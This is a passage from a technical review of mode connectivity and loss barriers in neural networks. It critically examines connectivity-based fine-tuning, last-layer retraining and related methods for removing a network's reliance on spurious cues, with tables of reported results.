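Zhou and colleagues' second condition is that this product of differences is zero in every layer. This condition can fail even for two networks that compute the same function. For example, v · relu(wx) equals relu(x) both at w = 2, v = ½ and at w = ½, v = 2. The neuron is active on the same inputs in both cases, but the network with the averaged weights outputs 1.5625 · relu(x). With 10 and 1/10 in place of 2 and ½, it outputs about 25.5 · relu(x).

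*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that barriers can be arbitrarily large in networks with activations of this kind. So Lubana and colleagues claim too much when they say that matching activation patterns guarantee a straight path in more general networks. They do note that weight decay tends to balance the layers, which makes such unbalanced pairs unlikely in practice.

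Zhou and colleagues found that both conditions held approximately for networks without a barrier, even though the two networks' features differed. The conditions require only that the differences don't interfere when the weights are averaged, so it seems connected networks can differ in what they compute.

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) comes closest to supplying the missing link. Its result covers two networks with one hidden layer, trained independently by the same procedure for the same time. If the networks are wide enough and the training steps small enough, then with high probability one network's hidden neurons can be reordered so that the output along the line between the two networks' weights nearly equals the weighted average of the outputs at the ends.

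The proof uses the fact that neurons in very wide networks evolve almost independently during training. The neurons in each network therefore resemble a large random sample from the same distribution, and two such samples can be paired so that the neurons in each pair are close together. The proof allows outgoing weights of either sign, but the main theorem assumes a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. The extension to deeper networks assumes independent weights, which holds at the start of training but has not been shown to hold afterwards.

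This proves that networks trained alike connect, but not that networks with the same invariances do. Two training procedures could produce the same invariances with quite different collections of neurons. In the limit the theorem describes, networks trained alike also compute nearly the same function, so the theorem can't account for the BERT models that differed only in their random seed and still generalized differently.

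In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) bound the size of the barrier by measuring how far the network's output along the line between two networks departs from the weighted average of the outputs at the ends. If the loss is convex in the output and can't change faster than some constant times the change in output, the barrier is at most that constant times the typical departure. This holds for outgoing weights of any sign. It is only an upper bound, so a large departure doesn't guarantee a barrier.

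Their experiments also show that the data can affect a barrier when both networks have the same task. They permanently fixed some of the weights at random values so that each neuron would tend to take the same role in every run, without reordering. They then trained pairs of networks on artificial clusters of points that varied in 2, 8 or 32 independent directions. Training accuracy at the midpoint between the networks was lower than at the ends by 46.4 percentage points with 2 directions, 15.7 with 8 and 6.1 with 32, averaged over two pairs each. When the data has few directions, many neurons can swap roles with little effect on the loss, so separate runs are less likely to assign them the same way.

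Bürgin and colleagues' account of such data also explains the single-neuron exception. When all the inputs lie in a small subspace, changing a neuron's weights at right angles to that subspace doesn't affect its output. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on one diagonal, so the output depends only on the sum of the two weights, which stays the same when the weights move from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The same move does change the output for (1, −1), which lies off the diagonal. A cue that always accompanies an equally simple attribute similarly lets the weights change without affecting the output. A counterfactual dataset prevents this by adding inputs in which the cue and the attribute disagree.

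## Why does ordinary fine-tuning often keep the old mechanism?

An obvious way to stop a classifier from relying on a cue is to fine-tune it on data without the cue. To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on images, some or all of which carried the planted cue, then fine-tuned each network for 100 passes through the original photographs, which have no cue. They varied the initial learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, between fine-tuning runs. In every run, they cut the rate to a tenth of its value after 40 passes and again after 80.

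They then aligned the old and new networks' neurons and measured accuracy along the straight line between them.

| Training images with the cue | Initial learning rate in fine-tuning | Line between old and new network, on images with the cue | Behaviour after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | small or medium | no barrier | responds to the cue much as before |
| Some | large | barrier | ignores the cue |
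| All | any | barrier | differs from the old network |

At the lower rates, even 100 passes through clean photographs did not stop the networks from relying on the cue.

The networks in the last row were trained with the cue in every image and did not use the photographs, so they had no other usable feature. Fine-tuning therefore had to build a new mechanism, even at a small learning rate. The other networks could already classify images without the cue, and fine-tuning could improve that ability without changing their response to the cue.

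Large learning rates discard much of what a network learned in pretraining. In a separate experiment, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks on only 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. A large rate made the networks ignore the box cue, but their accuracy on ordinary photographs was often poor. Lubana and colleagues compare this to training from scratch, which reached 47.5% accuracy with the same images. Fine-tuning at a medium rate reached 75.7%, but accuracy fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position.

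### Is the barrier responsible?

The experiment shows that barriers and changed behaviour occur together. The claim that the old mechanism persists because the network stays in the same basin is an inference, since the learning rate could affect both the barrier and the mechanism without either causing the other.

Hepburn and colleagues found that larger learning rates can produce barriers between networks whose training data contained no planted cue. Lubana and colleagues do not describe a control in which they fine-tune a network trained without the cue on the same clean photographs at the large rate. If a barrier appeared there too, we could infer little about the cue from the barrier in the cue experiment.

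The old mechanism may also persist at low learning rates simply because nothing in the clean data penalizes using the cue. If a neuron in an early layer responds only to the box, its output is always zero on photographs without boxes, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero too. Only weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, still changes them. If fine-tuning used the same batch size, momentum and weight decay as the original training, the neuron's weights would shrink over the whole run by about 1% at an initial learning rate of 0.001, 8% at 0.01 and 58% at 0.1. These figures are only a rough illustration, because normalization layers can cancel the shrinkage, but they show how a large rate could erase a mechanism that a small rate leaves mostly intact, even if loss barriers play no role.

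The learning rate can also influence which features a network learns in the first place. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data where a simple feature usually, but not always, matched the label. Larger learning rates made the networks rely more on a harder feature that always matched. They attribute this to images where the two features conflict. Networks trained at large rates misclassify these images with high confidence, which produces a large loss and therefore a strong correction. This explanation can't fully account for Lubana and colleagues' result, because their fine-tuning images contained no misplaced boxes.

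Fine-tuning data can even reward the old mechanism. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a head that attends to the annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. The head did this on 123 images before fine-tuning, and on 122 and 121 of them after two kinds of fine-tuning. The annotations correlated with how common disease was at each institution, so using them still helped, which is enough to explain why the mechanism persisted.

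To isolate the barrier's effect, an experiment would have to create the barrier deliberately while keeping the learning rate and data fixed. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, which Lubana and colleagues built on these results, comes closer to doing this.

### Do networks that use a cue also learn the object?

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) are more optimistic in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They argue that networks trained with a cue often learn the object's features as well, but that the last layer gives the cue too much weight. If so, only the last layer needs to change. Their method, deep feature reweighting, discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small dataset in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

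Their evidence includes networks trained on versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The table gives the lowest accuracy across combinations of bird type and background, or across bird types when the backgrounds are grey.

| Training images | Tested on land and water backgrounds | Tested on plain grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
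| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training images never showed a bird on the wrong background, and it did badly on such images. Yet it recognized birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained only on grey backgrounds. These networks started from ImageNet weights, so some of their ability to recognize birds probably came from pretraining.

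Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit as the cue and another picture below as the object. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could identify the object almost as accurately as a network trained without the cue. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could still do this if the object was another digit or a garment, but not if it was a car or a truck. So their claim holds when the cue is imperfect or the object is not much harder to learn than the cue.

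This agrees with Lubana and colleagues' explanation of the perfect-cue case, but the two groups disagree about imperfect cues. Lubana and colleagues found that retraining the last layer did not remove the network's reliance on an imperfect cue. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 60% of the original training images had a box as the cue. After last-layer retraining, accuracy was 71.6% on images without boxes but only 36.3% on images with boxes in random positions. The network had learned useful features of the objects, as Kirichenko and colleagues would predict, but it still often relied on the box instead.

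The retraining data probably explain much of this difference. Kirichenko and colleagues used images in which every combination of cue and label was equally common, so a last layer that relied on the cue would make mistakes. Lubana and colleagues used images without the cue, so the new layer was never trained on examples where the cue and label conflicted.

Another of their measurements suggests that the box and the object also share features. When they kept the box but swapped the photograph for a random one, the retrained network still chose the box's class 57.1% of the time. The new last layer started from random weights and was trained without boxes, so it could not have learned which position belonged to which class. The earlier layers must already have represented a box in the "ship" position much like a photograph of a ship, so a new last layer that learns to recognize ships from these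 features will also respond to the box.

### What later comparisons found

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found shared features of this kind in real medical images. Their networks classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and in the training data only benign cases had coloured patches on the skin. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But some neurons used by the new layer responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues identified these neurons from activation maps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate.

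Another oddity in their results is that, after retraining, both classes were easier to classify with a patch than without one (95.8% versus 77.7% for benign lesions and 98.6% versus 85.8% for malignant ones). If the network still took patches as evidence of a benign lesion, malignant lesions should have been harder to classify with a patch than without one. No malignant image originally had a patch, so the researchers added patches digitally. The new last layer may have learned to tell added patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut.

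*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) also supports the importance of balanced data. Last-layer retraining helped greatly when the combinations of cue and label were better balanced than in the original training set, but did not help when they were just as unbalanced. Retraining had seemed to help even in the unbalanced case, and Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that this was due to the way gradient descent fits the new layer, but their experiments did not support this. Two methods that appeared to work without balanced data were implicitly balancing it.

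Even balanced data can't restore a feature that the earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes lose key attributes before the last layer. They trained a new classifier on features from all layers, which significantly improved results for the worst-performing groups on several benchmarks.

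The size of the desired change matters too. On images with conflicting shape and texture, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

Retraining the last layer can make a network less sensitive to the cue, which counts as a change of mechanism under the behavioural definition. But the earlier layers stay the same, and *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that the cue remains just as easy to read from their output. This may matter if someone later fine-tunes the network on data in which the cue is useful again.

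### Entropic confinement

Even if a low-loss path connects a network that relies on a cue to one that ignores it, training may not follow that path. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* offers an explanation that does not require a loss barrier. Curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises around a point, tends to increase away from the two ends of a low-loss path, and the noise in SGD then pushes networks back toward the flatter ends.

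A toy model with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. The loss is

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²,

where g(y) is always positive. The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so the points with x = 0 form the flat floor of a valley. The weight y gives the position along the floor, and g(y) determines how steep the walls are there. Noise keeps knocking x away from zero. If the noise has strength T, the average of x² is T/g(y). The slope of the loss then produces an average force along the valley of

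−½ T g′(y)/g(y).

The paper leaves out the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the force's direction. The force points toward the part of the valley with less steep walls and is zero when there is no noise. In training, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

In the long run, the probability of finding the network near a given y is proportional to 1/√g(y). If the walls are four times as steep in the middle as at the end, the network is half as likely to be found in the middle. The effect grows quickly with more weights. With ten independent steep directions, all four times as steep in the middle, the network is about a thousand times less likely to be found there than at the end, even though the loss on the valley floor is the same in both places.

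To test this on real networks, the researchers connected CIFAR-10 image classifiers using Draxler and colleagues' method. The loss stayed roughly constant along most of each path, but the curvature rose away from the ends. The researchers then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches or larger learning rates, as the toy model predicts.

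Curvature also rose along straight lines between networks that had shared their early training, even when they had shared enough of it to remove the loss barrier. SGD may therefore be unlikely to move along a line from one network to the other even when the line has no loss barrier.

This could help explain why fine-tuning rarely moves a network along a low-loss path to a different mechanism, but the study did not test that. The networks at both ends of each path had learned from the same data, and the study did not check which features they used. Without the regular corrections, the networks also left the path in other directions, so they could end up somewhere other than its two ends.

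The force toward flatter regions gets stronger at large learning rates, yet Lubana and colleagues' networks stopped using the cue at those rates. The two results are compatible if large steps move a network out of its valley, or if the solutions that ignore the cue are flatter. Measuring the curvature between a cue network and its fine-tuned copy would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Do language models stay in the pretrained basin?

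*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that fine-tuning typically makes small changes that keep a model in the pretrained basin. Several recent measurements are consistent with this. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measured loss along the line between each of four pretrained models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and a version that developers had further trained to follow instructions. The loss fell steadily from each instruction-tuned model to its pretrained original, by only 0.04 to 0.09 nats in total (nats are the usual unit of loss for language models).

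Models trained by different methods can also be connected. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared a reinforcement learning method called GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. It found no significant drop in accuracy on the line between the resulting models.

Loss barriers do sometimes appear after fine-tuning. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* also tested two versions of a Qwen model that had received extensive further training on code or mathematics, and found that the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the path between these models and the original. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found a sharp barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same base, one with a method called RIFT and the other with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse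 answers. The loss in that experiment depended partly on the typical length of the models' answers.

Both papers treat a steady rise or fall in the loss along the path between two models as a sign that they share a basin, or use the size of the rise to judge that they don't. Neither test is decisive, because a barrier depends on whether the loss along the path exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

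Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use "basin" in a different sense. They added random changes to a single model's weights and recorded its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Larger models tolerated larger changes. The plateau and collapse appeared when each answer was scored as right or wrong, but the likelihood the models assigned to answers changed smoothly.

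Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities as long as the model stays inside such a basin. But the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on data similar to its original training data moved it in a direction about as harmless as a random one. Moving toward a version fine-tuned on less similar data reduced its scores sooner. Ten steps of training on harmful requests destroyed its safety behaviour but left its other abilities intact, so a model can lose one learned behaviour while remaining in the basin for others.

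### Old mechanisms in fine-tuned language models

Studies of internal circuits give more direct evidence about mechanisms. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-small on a task of picking a larger number. The model improved, but its circuit for the task resembled the one researchers had found in the original model. The attention head the study examined also worked the same way, so fine-tuning seemed to strengthen an existing mechanism.

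A language model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to a wrong option if the user adds a cue such as "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that in three of the five models they tested, eight attention heads accounted for most such switches across four kinds of cue. When they reset these heads to their outputs without the cue, 69% to 92% of the switched answers became correct again, compared with at most 8% when they reset random sets of heads.

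The heads appear to exist before a pretrained model is trained to be an assistant. Gupta and colleagues took the assistant's weights that determine what these heads attend to and what they output, and replaced them with the pretrained model's. This barely changed how often the assistant switched its answer, so assistant training had not created the behaviour by changing those weights.

They also fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no such cues. In a chat format, it then followed cues at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The pretrained model had rarely answered correctly in that format, so it had few correct answers that a cue could change. As in the image experiments, training without the cue did not remove the model's reliance on it, and here it also extended that reliance to a new format. These results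 come from multiple-choice questions. The heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

Fine-tuning does not always reuse old mechanisms. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that many earlier studies chose tasks the pretrained model could already do. On mathematical tasks where fine-tuning greatly improved performance, it formed new circuits, mostly by changing the connections between components rather than adding components. This resembles the perfect-cue case, where the network had no useful mechanism to keep.

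None of these circuit studies reports whether there was a loss barrier between the original and fine-tuned models. Gupta and colleagues used the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model families, whose developers have released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Measuring the loss on the lines between those checkpoints, with and without cues in the prompts, would show whether the stages that change how a model responds to cues also produce barriers.

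## How does connectivity-based fine-tuning switch a mechanism, and how well?

Lubana and colleagues designed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) to stop networks from relying on a cue. It trains a network to classify clean images while creating a loss barrier between its new weights and its old ones. Under Conjecture 1, a barrier implies different mechanisms, so creating one should change the network's mechanism. The barrier doesn't determine what the new mechanism will be, so another part of the method favours networks that ignore the cue.

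CBFT needs the original labelled training images, many of which carry the cue, and a small clean set of labelled images without it. The two sets contain different photographs, so CBFT does not need the same picture with and without the cue.

### The three terms

Call the original training set D_C and the clean set D_NC. The old weights θ_C stay fixed while training adjusts the new weights θ to minimize the sum of three terms:

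1. Clean-data term: L(D_NC; θ)
2. Barrier term: average over t of |1 − L(D_C; (1−t)θ + tθ_C)|
3. Invariance term: (1/K) · Σₖ ‖rₖ(D_C) − rₖ(D_NC)‖²

Here L is the cross-entropy loss and K is the number of classes. The vector rₖ is the new network's average representation of the images in class k, taken from the layer just before the output.

The clean-data term is ordinary fine-tuning. The barrier term pushes the loss on the original training images toward 1 at random points on the line between the new network and the old one. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability a network assigns to the correct label, so a loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37%. Without a fixed target, training could raise this loss indefinitely. Lubana and colleagues describe the target as an upper bound, but the barrier term uses the absolute difference from 1, so it penalizes a loss of 1.5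 as much as a loss of 0.5.

The invariance term pulls together the average representations of each class with and without the cue, which is a weaker condition than ignoring the cue. Suppose the representation is a single number, and two ship photographs give 0.4 and 0.6 without a box but 0 and 1 with one. The average is 0.5 both times, so there is no penalty, even though the box changed both representations. A network that uses the box when it is present and the object otherwise might also escape most of the penalty, because it could represent a ship similarly with or without the box.

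### How the barrier term changes the weights

The method draws t from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. Lubana and colleagues chose this distribution to put the barrier near the middle of the line. It favors the middle only mildly, with about 56% of draws falling between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% under a uniform distribution.

Suppose t is 0.3, so the intermediate network takes 70% of each weight from the new network and 30% from the old one. If its loss on a batch of original training images is 0.2, which is below the target, the update should raise it. Changing the new weights by some amount changes the intermediate network's weights by only 0.7 times as much, so the gradient for the new weights is the gradient at the intermediate network multiplied by 1 − t. This factor approaches zero close to the old network, where the new weights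 have little influence.

Lubana and colleagues have to apply this factor explicitly because training gives gradients for the intermediate network rather than the new one. They therefore alternate between updates for the barrier term and the invariance term.

### Results on planted cues

Lubana and colleagues evaluated CBFT with ResNet-18 networks on the three datasets with planted cues. They trained each network on 47,500 images, of which 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% carried the cue, and kept 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. CBFT ran for 20 passes with an initial learning rate of 0.01, as in medium-rate fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 80% of the training images had a box. Results are averaged over three seeds, except those for training from scratch.

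| Method | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 64.4% | 63.8% | 18.8% | 48.0% |
| CBFT | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |
| Training from scratch on the clean images | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

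The CBFT network's accuracy was about 70% whether the box was absent, in the right place or in a random place. When the photograph no longer matched the box, the network predicted the box's class about as often as chance. Its predictions therefore depended on the box as little as those of a network trained from scratch, but it recognized far more objects.

A single test would not be enough to establish invariance to the box. The network in the fourth row had almost the same accuracy with and without the box, but its accuracy fell to 18.8% when the box moved.

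CBFT is sometimes a little less accurate on clean images than medium-rate fine-tuning. On Dominoes with a cue share of 60%, CBFT scored 72.0% without the cue, while medium-rate fine-tuning scored 77.4%. On CIFAR-10 with a cue share of 90%, CBFT scored slightly higher, at 67.9% versus 67.2%.

CBFT worked much less well on CIFAR-100, where it reduced the network's reliance on the cue without removing it. With a cue share of 80%, the CBFT network scored 34.6% without the cue, 69.3% with it and 23.0% when the cue was random. When the photograph was random, the network still chose the cue's class 27.9% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Medium-rate fine-tuning left the network more reliant on the cue, with corresponding figures of 33.6%, 99.0%, 11.4% and 90.5%. With random photographs, the CBFT network chose the cue's class more often as the cue share grew, from 14.6% of the time at 60%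 to 46.0% at 90%. Lubana and colleagues' description of CBFT networks as completely invariant to the cue therefore doesn't fit CIFAR-100.

One possible reason is that 2,500 clean images provide only 25 examples of each CIFAR-100 class, compared with 250 for CIFAR-10, so the class averages in the invariance term are less reliable. The target loss of 1 may also be unsuitable. A network that ignores the box and classifies 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly could well have a loss near 1, but one that classifies only 35% of CIFAR-100 images correctly would usually have a much higher loss. The barrier term would push that loss down, and relying on the box is an easy way to lower it. Trying a higher target on CIFAR-100 would test this second explanation. Lubana and colleagues report that the method is fairly robust to the target's exact value, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

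### Removing one term at a time

Lubana and colleagues also ran CBFT without the barrier term and without the invariance term. These are the results for a cue share of 80%:

| Dataset | Version | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full CBFT | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | No barrier term | 71.6% | 89.9% | 66.3% | 23.5% |
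| CIFAR-10 | No invariance term | 69.3% | 64.8% | 68.1% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Full CBFT | 34.6% | 69.3% | 23.0% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | No barrier term | 34.6% | 99.9% | 11.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | No invariance term | 34.1% | 70.2% | 23.5% | 36.7% |
| Dominoes | Full CBFT | 70.8% | 69.7% | 65.9% | 11.9% |
| Dominoes | No barrier term | 74.5% | 93.3% | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| Dominoes | No invariance term | 71.3% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 6.9% |

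Lubana and colleagues conclude that a network trained without the barrier term can't break its reliance on the cue. This is clearly true for CIFAR-100, but too strong for CIFAR-10 and Dominoes. With a random cue, medium-rate fine-tuning scored 37.6% on CIFAR-10 and 41.7% on Dominoes, while CBFT without the barrier term scored 66.3% and 63.5%, close to the full method's scores. These networks still gained about 18 points from a matching cue, so they had not become invariant to it. But much of the protection against misleading cues seems to come from matching the class averages, which doesn't involve barriers.

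Without the invariance term, the Dominoes network did badly whenever a garment was present. Lubana and colleagues explain that a network can create a barrier by becoming anti-correlated with the cue, which means learning not to predict the class the garment indicates. The accuracy of 6.9% with a random photograph fits this, since guessing would give 10%.

But avoiding the garment's own class can't be the whole explanation. A random garment usually indicates a wrong class, so avoiding that class should do little harm, yet accuracy was almost as low with random garments (22.2%) as with matching ones (20.1%). The network may have learned to associate each garment with a particular wrong class, or garments may have disrupted its predictions more generally. In either case, it failed on images like those in the original training set, which the barrier term rewards.

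### Is the barrier responsible?

The comparison between CBFT and ordinary fine-tuning is uneven because CBFT also uses the 47,500 original training images. The other methods fine-tune only on the 2,500 clean images, which don't contain the cue. CBFT without the barrier term is a fairer baseline because it uses both sets. The barrier term has an effect relative to that baseline, and the effect is large on CIFAR-100.

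However, the effect may not come from the barrier. Some points on the line are at or near the new network, where the barrier term directly penalizes a low loss on the original training images. When fine-tuning begins, the new and old weights are the same, so every point on the line is the same network. On average, the barrier term then raises that network's loss on the original images, at half strength because the average of 1 − t is one half.

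A simple calculation shows how the term mixes two different effects. Suppose the old network has zero loss on the original images, and consider four possible new networks:

| New network | Loss at point t on the line | Loss barrier | Value of the barrier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the old one | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does worse on the original images, no barrier | 1 − t | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same function, neurons reordered | 4t(1 − t) | 1 | 0.29 |
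| Does worse on the original images, with a barrier | 1 until very close to the old network | almost 1 | almost 0 |

The second network halves the penalty without a barrier, by doing worse on images with the cue. The third gets an even lower penalty although its predictions haven't changed. This is possible because CBFT doesn't align the two networks' neurons before computing the loss on the line, and Conjecture 1 applies only to barriers that remain after alignment.

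Reordered neurons are unlikely to explain the published results. The new network starts from the old weights, and 20 passes of gradient descent would probably not rearrange many neurons. The four accuracy tests also show that behaviour changed. The direct penalty on the new network is a more serious problem, and it makes CBFT's success weak evidence that disconnecting two networks changes the mechanism.

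The missing control would replace the barrier term with ½ · |1 − L(D_C; θ)|, which penalizes low loss only at the new network, not along the line to the old network. The data, the learning rate and the other two terms would stay the same. If this version worked as well as CBFT, the line would be unnecessary.

A second version should create a barrier without penalizing success. It would align the two networks, raise only the excess over the weighted average of the end losses, and keep the new network's loss on the original images low. A network can meet that last condition without using the cue, because the objects also predict the labels. If this version removed the reliance on the cue and the first one did not, the barrier would be responsible for the change. Lubana and colleagues tested neither version in their ablations, and their tables don't give the height of the barriers that CBFT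 created.

### A mechanism can change without a barrier

Even if barriers can change mechanisms, mechanisms can also change without them. The abstract of an early version of Lubana et al.'s paper makes the stronger claim that linearly connected modes are mechanistically similar. If that were true, changing a mechanism would always require a barrier.

Last-layer retraining can reduce a network's reliance on a feature without creating a loss barrier. When the earlier layers are fixed, cross-entropy is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so no dataset can produce a barrier on the line between the old and new last layers. Kirichenko and colleagues still made networks rely less on backgrounds by retraining the last layer on balanced images. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) likewise reports that models in the same low-loss basin can perform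 differently.

Leaving the basin may still help when the earlier layers have merged the cue with the object, as they seemed to do in Lubana and colleagues' box experiment.

### Later uses of the idea

Nobody appears to have tested CBFT on natural cues, but *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, presents it as a promising way to make models rely on invariant relationships instead of spurious ones. Nothing in CBFT's objective limits how many weights change, although the survey also describes the method as changing few parameters.

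A test on natural images would need a clean set, which may be hard to collect when nobody knows exactly what the cue is. Waterbirds, which has plain grey versions, would be a reasonable place to start.

In *Class Incremental Learning with Multi-Teacher Distillation*, Wen, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the link between barriers and mechanisms to keeping a network from forgetting old classes as it learns new ones in stages. Copies of the earlier network act as teachers to prevent this forgetting. They wanted the teachers to make different predictions. Networks trained with different random seeds met this goal well and lay in separate low-loss regions, but training several networks is slow.

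Wen and colleagues created such teachers with little compute by copying the later layers of one network and reordering their neurons. Reordering moves a copy to another low-loss region but leaves its predictions unchanged, as with the third network in the table above. Because a barrier alone didn't make the networks behave differently, they also added noise to each copy's input features and penalized similarity between the copies' final representations. The complete method improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet.

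Their preliminary experiments also show that differences between the teachers aren't enough to train a better network. When they fine-tuned the teachers with a very large learning rate, the teachers' predictions became more varied, but their average accuracy fell to 50.2%, from 65.7% at a moderate rate, and the network that learned from them also performed worse.

*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) keeps the behavioural definition of a mechanism but does not use loss barriers. It studies distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The experiments used a version of Dominoes with a third predictive feature, a patch of random pixels whose position depends on the class. When the teacher's and student's training data both contained the patch, ordinary distillation produced students that used it and ignored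 the photograph and the garment.

Wu and colleagues then tried two other training objectives, which constrain what the student computes rather than where its weights lie. One trains the student to also match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, and the other encourages the two networks' internal representations to carry the same information. These objectives often reduced the bias toward simple features or made the student more faithful to its teacher, but neither transferred mechanisms perfectly.

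### Other ways to remove a cue

Most competing methods also act on behaviour or on particular components, and they require different amounts of knowledge about the cue. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a standard method called Group DRO, which divides the training images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest. This requires group labels for the training data. CBFT needs only the two sets of images, though someone must still know the cue well enough to collect the clean set.

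*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) avoids group labels by searching a trained network's internal representations for features that act as shortcuts, then retraining the network to be invariant to them. This resembles CBFT's invariance term, except that ShortcutProbe has to find the cue first.

*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) is more like the barrier term, because it trains two networks in parallel and pushes one away from the other. The first learns normally and is likely to pick up shortcuts. The second also learns to classify the images, but a penalty encourages its saliency map to be the opposite of the first network's. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an image affects the prediction, so the second network should give little importance to whatever the first relies on. This could also push it away from useful features if the first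 network has learned them. The method assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task, which is consistent with simplicity bias.

Other methods edit a trained network directly. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats images with the spurious feature as a made-up subclass and removes that subclass by changing one weight. The strength of the edit is adjustable, and the method matches or beats leading methods. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that editing a ResNet-34 with ten cleaned images substantially reduced its reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds. CBFT used 2,500 clean images, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

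Several methods aim to prevent fine-tuning from introducing or strengthening a shortcut in large pretrained models. *StarFT* (2025) fine-tunes models that match images with text. A language model writes descriptions that mention possible confounding features, and the training then discourages the image model from extracting more of those features. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 14.3%, while other methods for robust fine-tuning made performance worse. *FiLoRA* (2026) trains small sets of added weights to control which features a model relies on. Removing spurious features from the input changed the model's predictions much less than those of a fully fine-tuned model.

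Sun and Troitskii's method in *Shortcuts in the Tail* requires neither retraining nor group labels. It subtracts a language model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, splits the difference into components ranked by size, and discards the smallest. Across three models and four classification tasks, this always reduced the performance gap associated with spurious features, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the gap shrank by up to a factor of five. The method undoes part of the fine-tuning, whereas CBFT pushes the network away from its earlier weights. Undoing fine-tuning makes sense if it introduced the shortcut, but would not help if the original model already had it.

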